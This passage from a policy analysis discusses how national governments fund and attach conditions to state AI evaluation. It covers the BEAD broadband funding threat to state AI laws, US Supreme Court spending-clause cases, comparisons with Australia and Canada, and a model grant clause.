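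National money can also replace state money. If a state plans to spend $2 million on testing and receives a $2 million grant, it can cut its own contribution to zero and do no more testing than it had planned. In a 2004 study of federal grants for American schools with many poor pupils, the economist Nora Gordon found that school spending at first rose by about as much as the grants. Within about three years, local governments had cut their own contributions enough to cancel most of the increase. A grant for AI testing could therefore appear much more effective in its first annual evaluation than in its fourth.

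A matching grant reduces this risk, because a state that spends nothing gets nothing. But if the national government pays nine dollars for each state dollar, officials will be tempted to relabel ordinary software testing as AI evaluation. To prevent this, the national government could match only spending above what the state spent before the programme began. This would be unfair to states that started early, so they should get credit for some of their existing work.

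States may also bid against each other, most damagingly for scarce testing staff. Suppose 20 qualified people are willing to work for state governments, and five states raise their salary offers by $100,000. If nobody else enters the field, the states pay $2 million more a year for the same 20 people. A common pay scale would prevent this. States could also lend staff to a shared evaluator for a year or two, which would give small states access to people they could not hire permanently.

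Competition to host an evaluator is less harmful if the bids improve the evaluator. A secure building next to a good university helps, while a tax break for a public body mostly moves money from one government to another. The national government could limit the bidding by publishing the site requirements and a maximum contribution before it invites offers.

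## Attaching conditions to grants

A national government that pays for state testing will usually attach conditions. To build evaluation capacity, it might give a state $2 million a year to train AI inspectors and run a common set of test cases, and stop paying if the state does neither. It can also use conditions to discourage regulation, for example by refusing broadband funds to a state that keeps its frontier AI law.

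The inspector grant gives the government trained staff and test results that other states can use, and a state that declines is no worse off. The broadband condition, by contrast, gets rid of a state law, and a state that declines loses money meant for internet connections. A single grant can combine the two, for example by funding hospital testing on the condition that a state adopts the national test and drops a stricter one of its own. Governments should keep funding for testing separate from conditions that remove state laws, so that a state can train inspectors without giving up its own rules.

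### Three tests from the Supreme Court

Congress cannot order American states to run a federal programme, but it can pay them to. Three Supreme Court cases set the main limits on the conditions it may attach to the money.

*Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981) requires Congress to state clearly any conditions it attaches to grants to states. Residents of a Pennsylvania institution for people with disabilities argued that a federal funding law obliged the state to treat them in less restrictive places. The Court disagreed because Congress had not clearly made this a condition of the money. A state that accepts a grant enters something like a contract, so it has to be able to tell what it is agreeing to.

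*South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) requires a grant condition to relate to the grant programme's purpose. Congress had told the transport secretary to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court accepted the link because young people were driving across state lines to drink where the drinking age was lower, which made the highways more dangerous. It did not define how close the link must be. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, arguing that a drinking age had too little to do with building roads.

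*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) shows when pressure becomes coercion. Congress had expanded Medicaid, and a state that refused the expansion could lose all its federal Medicaid money, not just the new funds. That was more than 10% of an average state's budget, compared with less than 0.5% of South Dakota's in *Dole*. Seven justices found this threat unconstitutional, and the Court let the government withhold only the money for the expansion.

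All three cases concerned conditions in laws that Congress had passed. If a president or an agency adds a condition, a court will first ask whether Congress authorized it. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), a federal appeals court held that the president needed authority from Congress to withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies. That court's rulings bind federal trial courts in California.

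### How broadband money became a threat to state AI laws

The 2021 infrastructure law created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme and gave it $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the programme through the states. States had planned to spend the money they did not need for building networks, called non-deployment funding, on things like digital skills training.

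Congress was the first to consider using this programme against state AI laws. In May 2025, the House passed an outright ten-year moratorium on such laws. Senator Ted Cruz turned the moratorium into a funding condition, because the Senate's budget procedure is only for measures that affect spending or revenue. An early version put states' existing BEAD money at risk. A later one covered states that took a share of $500 million in new money, though opponents argued its wording could still apply to the existing funds. The Senate then removed the whole provision.

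Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which advised agencies with AI-related discretionary funding to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The plan also said that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it did not explain how agencies should identify them. Because the advice concerned the effectiveness of AI funding, it was easier to defend under *Dole* than a condition on rural broadband funding.

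Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which also set up the task force to sue states, went further. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025). By the same deadline, NTIA was to announce that states with listed laws were ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the funding period.

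The order covers more than frontier models, but it could easily reach frontier laws. The list had to include any law that might force developers to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution, including its protection of free speech. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois all require disclosure, so Commerce could list them if it thought those requirements might be unconstitutional. Brooke Donilon, NTIA's chief of staff, said in March 2026 that the restriction would affect "a handful of states" whose laws directly affect AI's development and success, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). The three frontier laws fit that description well.

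### The missing guidance

States could not carry on with their earlier plans while they waited. NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* had rewritten the programme's rules in June 2025 to cut costs. The agency had also withdrawn its approval for all non-deployment activities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Non-Deployment Funds Unlikely to be Clawed Back, Experts Say* (2026). The cheaper building plans left about $21 billion, almost half the programme's budget, with no approved use.

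NTIA's guidance was due on 11 March 2026. Five days earlier, its head, Arielle Roth, said the agency needed more time to review comments (Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026)). In June she promised it for "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Mondaq's *How AI Governance Is Being Built In Real Time* reports that Commerce's list of onerous laws had also stalled by then.

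On 3 September NTIA announced that states would spend some of the $21 billion on another round of building. Later guidance will cover the other uses and which states' AI laws would make them ineligible (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). NTIA first wants to know what the new round will cost. Choosing the locations could take 97 days, bidding another 90, and federal approval 90 more, so the process could last until about June 2027.

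The new round will also reduce the funding that the AI condition puts at risk. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that the round could cost between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). That would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion. The cost could be lower, because Santorelli assumed up to a million extra locations, while an NTIA presentation gave a tentative figure of about 477,000.

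Six senators from both parties complained about the delay at the end of September. One of them, Jeanne Shaheen, said New Hampshire had received $18.6 million for building networks and had nearly $200 million left for other uses (Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). Nebraska was still waiting in late November. It had received about $57 million of its initial $405 million award, and the rest "may or may not come to the state", according to Bamer, in *Feds offer new agreement framework for states working with satellite providers*.

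Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised senators in February that the government would not take the money back, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Broadband program uncertainty has lawmakers, states on watch*. Roth has said that returning it to the Treasury would require an act of Congress.

### Whether any state has lost money or changed its law

No state is known to have lost broadband money because of an AI law. As of June 2026, the White House had given no sign of withholding funds from any state for that reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). NTIA has since postponed the guidance that would name the excluded states, so all states with non-deployment money have had to wait, including those that have passed no frontier law. The delay is partly due to the AI condition, because NTIA has to decide which states to exclude,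 but the agency also has to settle how the other states may spend the money.

There is no documented case of a state repealing or weakening an AI law to keep its BEAD money. Colorado is the most plausible candidate because the order singled out only its law, but the lawsuits and the governor's reservations could also explain why the state replaced it. New York and Illinois enacted their frontier AI laws after the order.

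The threat may still have discouraged some legislators. The Los Angeles Times reports that some Republican leaders cited the order when they blocked AI bills. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by July, compared with 39 a year earlier. The number of laws fell much less, from 121 to 109. The new laws were more often about subjects such as child safety and data centres, which the order required officials to leave alone when drafting a national law.

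If the threat of losing BEAD funding had deterred states from passing AI laws, states with more to lose should have passed fewer. States that had enacted an AI law by July averaged $742 million in BEAD funding and the others averaged $921 million, but this difference depends on California, which had one of the largest awards and had not yet passed an AI law that year. Counting California among the states with laws reverses the comparison, to $874 million for states with laws and $780 million for those without. The averages also don't account for bills that legislators never introduced, so the effect of the threat remains uncertain.

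### Applying the tests to California

California is a good test case because it has a frontier AI law, SB 53, and a large BEAD award. Its total allocation is about $1.86 billion, of which $1.42 billion is for building networks. It could lose the remaining $440 million or so if Commerce put SB 53 on the list.

California's best argument would be that the 2021 law gave it no notice of the condition and gave the government no authority to impose it. The law lists what states may do with leftover money and lets NTIA approve other uses that serve the programme's goals, but it does not mention AI regulation. California also knew the size of its allocation more than two years before the order. The government could reply that California has not yet signed for the $440 million and would see the condition before it did. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about notice, but it does not show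 that Congress authorised the condition. House Democrats made a related argument in a March letter to Roth, calling the condition "blatantly unlawful" and an impoundment (a refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated).

The condition's relation to the programme's purpose is more open to dispute. The order required NTIA to explain how conflicting state AI laws threaten BEAD-funded networks, the growth of AI applications that need fast connections, and the goal of universal access. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents the order as protecting innovation from inconsistent and costly state rules. A more specific argument is that people have more reason to pay for fast internet if useful AI services run on it, and that a company that builds networks may use AI to plan or manage them.

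This argument is weak against a frontier law. SB 53's duties on AI developers do not raise the cost of running a cable to a farmhouse, whereas a drinking age of 21 had a much more direct effect on highway safety. The link looks weaker still because Donilon described the targeted laws in terms of the success of AI rather than broadband. The government would have a better case if states spent the money on AI infrastructure, as a bill introduced in December 2025 would allow. Despite the weak link, California could not be confident of winning on this point, because the Supreme Court has never struck down a funding condition solely because it was unrelated to the programme.

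California would almost certainly lose a coercion claim, because $440 million is about 0.14% of its 2025–26 state budget of about $321 billion. New Hampshire has more at stake relative to its size. Its two-year budget is about $16 billion, or $8 billion a year.

| Condition | Money at risk | Share of one year's state budget | Coercive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking age (*Dole*) | 5% of certain highway funds | Less than 0.5% | No |
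| Medicaid expansion (*NFIB*) | All federal Medicaid money | More than 10% | Yes |
| BEAD condition, California | About $440 million, paid once | About 0.14% | Almost certainly not |
| BEAD condition, New Hampshire | Nearly $200 million, paid once | About 2.5% | Probably not, but no case settles it |

The condition is therefore vulnerable mainly because the president imposed it without Congress. If Congress clearly attached the same condition to new money, the arguments about notice and authority would no longer apply. California would have to argue that the condition is too weakly related to broadband, and the Court has been lenient about how closely conditions must relate to a grant's purpose. States that want lasting protection should ask Congress to write the permitted uses of the money into law.

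### California and the net neutrality condition

A separate condition on the same programme has already put California in a similar position, though it concerns internet providers rather than AI. In November 2025 NTIA added "Condition 50" to its grant terms. If a company receives BEAD money, states cannot enforce rules against it on broadband prices or net neutrality, the principle that providers must treat all websites and apps equally. The restriction can cover the company's services outside the funded areas, according to Keith (2026) in *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality*. It lasts 14 years and includes laws a state has not yet passed, according to Dayen (2026) in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*.

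Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, estimated that the condition could cost Californians up to $16 billion by 2040, about eleven times the $1.42 billion grant. The group opposes the condition, but even a quarter of its upper estimate would exceed the grant.

California accepted the money in early November while disputing the condition (Johnson 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). The head of its utilities commission wrote to NTIA that unconstitutional terms could not bind the commission, and that the commission had no power to stop other state bodies from enforcing California's laws. NTIA answered that this letter was not part of the agreement. California will not sign contracts with providers until the two sides settle what the condition means, and it may sue, according to UA.News' *California accepts $1.42bn while preserving net neutrality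 laws*, which summarises an Ars Technica report. The outcome affects about 270,000 homes and businesses.

A state with a frontier AI law could face the same choice if NTIA ever issues its guidance. Signing under protest keeps the money available, but the state must then dispute the meaning of a document it has signed. Suing first avoids that problem but could delay the money for years.

### Australia's section 96 grants

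Australian states have much less legal protection. Section 96 of the constitution lets the national parliament give money to any state "on such terms and conditions as the Parliament thinks fit". The High Court has read these words broadly, and it has no equivalent of the American coercion test.

The most important result concerned income tax, which both the national government and the states levied until 1942. The national parliament then set its own tax so high that state taxes on top of it would have been politically almost impossible, and offered grants to states that stopped taxing incomes. Four states challenged the scheme and lost. The court held that a strong inducement was not a legal command, because each state could still refuse the grant and keep its tax. No state has levied its own income tax since, and the states have depended heavily on national grants, which makes later conditions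 harder to refuse.

Australia's national government could use section 96 in the same way to make a state drop a frontier AI law, or to pay for inspectors. The legal test is much the same for both, so states would have to negotiate their protection in the funding agreement.

Australia has also used grants with graduated penalties. From 1997 the national government paid states to carry out agreed competition reforms, and an independent council assessed their progress. States that fell behind could lose part of the payment. Western Australia lost some of its payment partly because it kept its restrictions on shop opening hours. The grants still put pressure on states to change their laws, but the states had agreed to the reforms beforehand and did not lose the whole payment for missing one.

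### Canada's federal spending power

Canada's constitution does not mention a federal spending power, but the courts accept that Parliament may offer provinces money with conditions attached, even in areas that provinces control. Quebec has long objected to this practice.

Canada's federal government successfully attached conditions to health grants through the Canada Health Act of 1984. Some provinces let doctors charge patients more than the public insurance paid. The act required the federal government to reduce a province's grant by one dollar for each dollar of these charges, and to return the money if the province ended them within three years. The government withheld about C$245 million. All the provinces had complied by April 1987, and the government refunded the whole sum.

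This condition had several advantages over the BEAD one. It tied health money to a health rule, provinces could measure the charges, and the penalty matched the size of the breach. The refund also gave provinces a reason to fix the problem quickly. The condition still pressured provinces to change their laws, but a province knew what it had to do and what it would lose if it refused.

Canadian provinces have less protection when the federal government changes a funding agreement. Under the Canada Assistance Plan, it had agreed to pay half of the provinces' welfare costs. In 1990 it capped growth in its payments to the three richest provinces at 5% a year, without their consent. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the cap in 1991 because Parliament remained free to change the law. A province that hired AI inspectors relying on a federal promise of funding would face the same risk, so it should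 ask for several years' money in advance.

### A model clause for an evaluation grant

The following clause is for a national grant that helps states check AI products in places like hospitals and schools. The figures of $2 million a year for three years are illustrative, and governments would need to adjust them to the size of the state.

1. **Purpose.** "This grant pays for inspectors and tests of AI products that public services use. A state's other laws on AI do not affect its eligibility." The BEAD condition linked broadband money to laws on a different subject. Here the condition concerns the same work as the money, and the second sentence stops a later administration from using the grant against a frontier law.

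2. **Measurable duty.** "Each year the state employs at least three trained inspectors, tests at least 40 products with the common test set, and shares the results with the other participating states. Its inspectors find at least eight of ten faults that the national evaluator has planted in trial products." No state could tell whether its AI law was "onerous", because Commerce had not published the list. A state can count inspectors and tests. The planted faults discourage it from rushing through 40 poor tests to keep the money, a danger that OSHA recognised in its measures of state workplace safety programmes.

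3. **Notice.** "The national government publishes all the terms at least 12 months before the first payment and adds none during the three years. If it misses a date for issuing guidance, the state may spend the money under the last published terms." NTIA withdrew its approval of states' plans and then missed its own dates for replacing it. Under this clause the delay would not stop the state from paying its inspectors. The national government should also set aside all $6 million at the start, since Canada's provinces found that a promise of future payments was not secure.

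4. **Graduated withholding.** "After a first shortfall, the state submits a plan to correct it and loses nothing. After another, the national government withholds the same percentage of that year's grant as the percentage of tests the state failed to complete, up to half. It pays this money if the state catches up within a year. It may not withhold money from any other programme." If the state completed 30 of its 40 tests in the second year of trouble, it would temporarily lose 25%, or $500,000. The BEAD condition would have taken all of a state's non-deployment money over a single law, and the Medicaid expansion threatened an entire health programme. The refund follows the Canadian example. A state whose inspectors miss too many planted faults should retrain them before they approve more products.

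5. **Appeal.** "The national government gives written reasons before it withholds money. The state has 30 days to appeal to a panel of three people, one chosen by each government and a chair whom both accept. The panel decides within 60 days, and payments continue until then." California and NTIA disagree about what their agreement means, and neither has to accept the other's reading unless a court decides. A panel could settle most such disputes in three months. Either side could still go to court afterwards, but the inspectors would not lose their salaries while the two governments argued.
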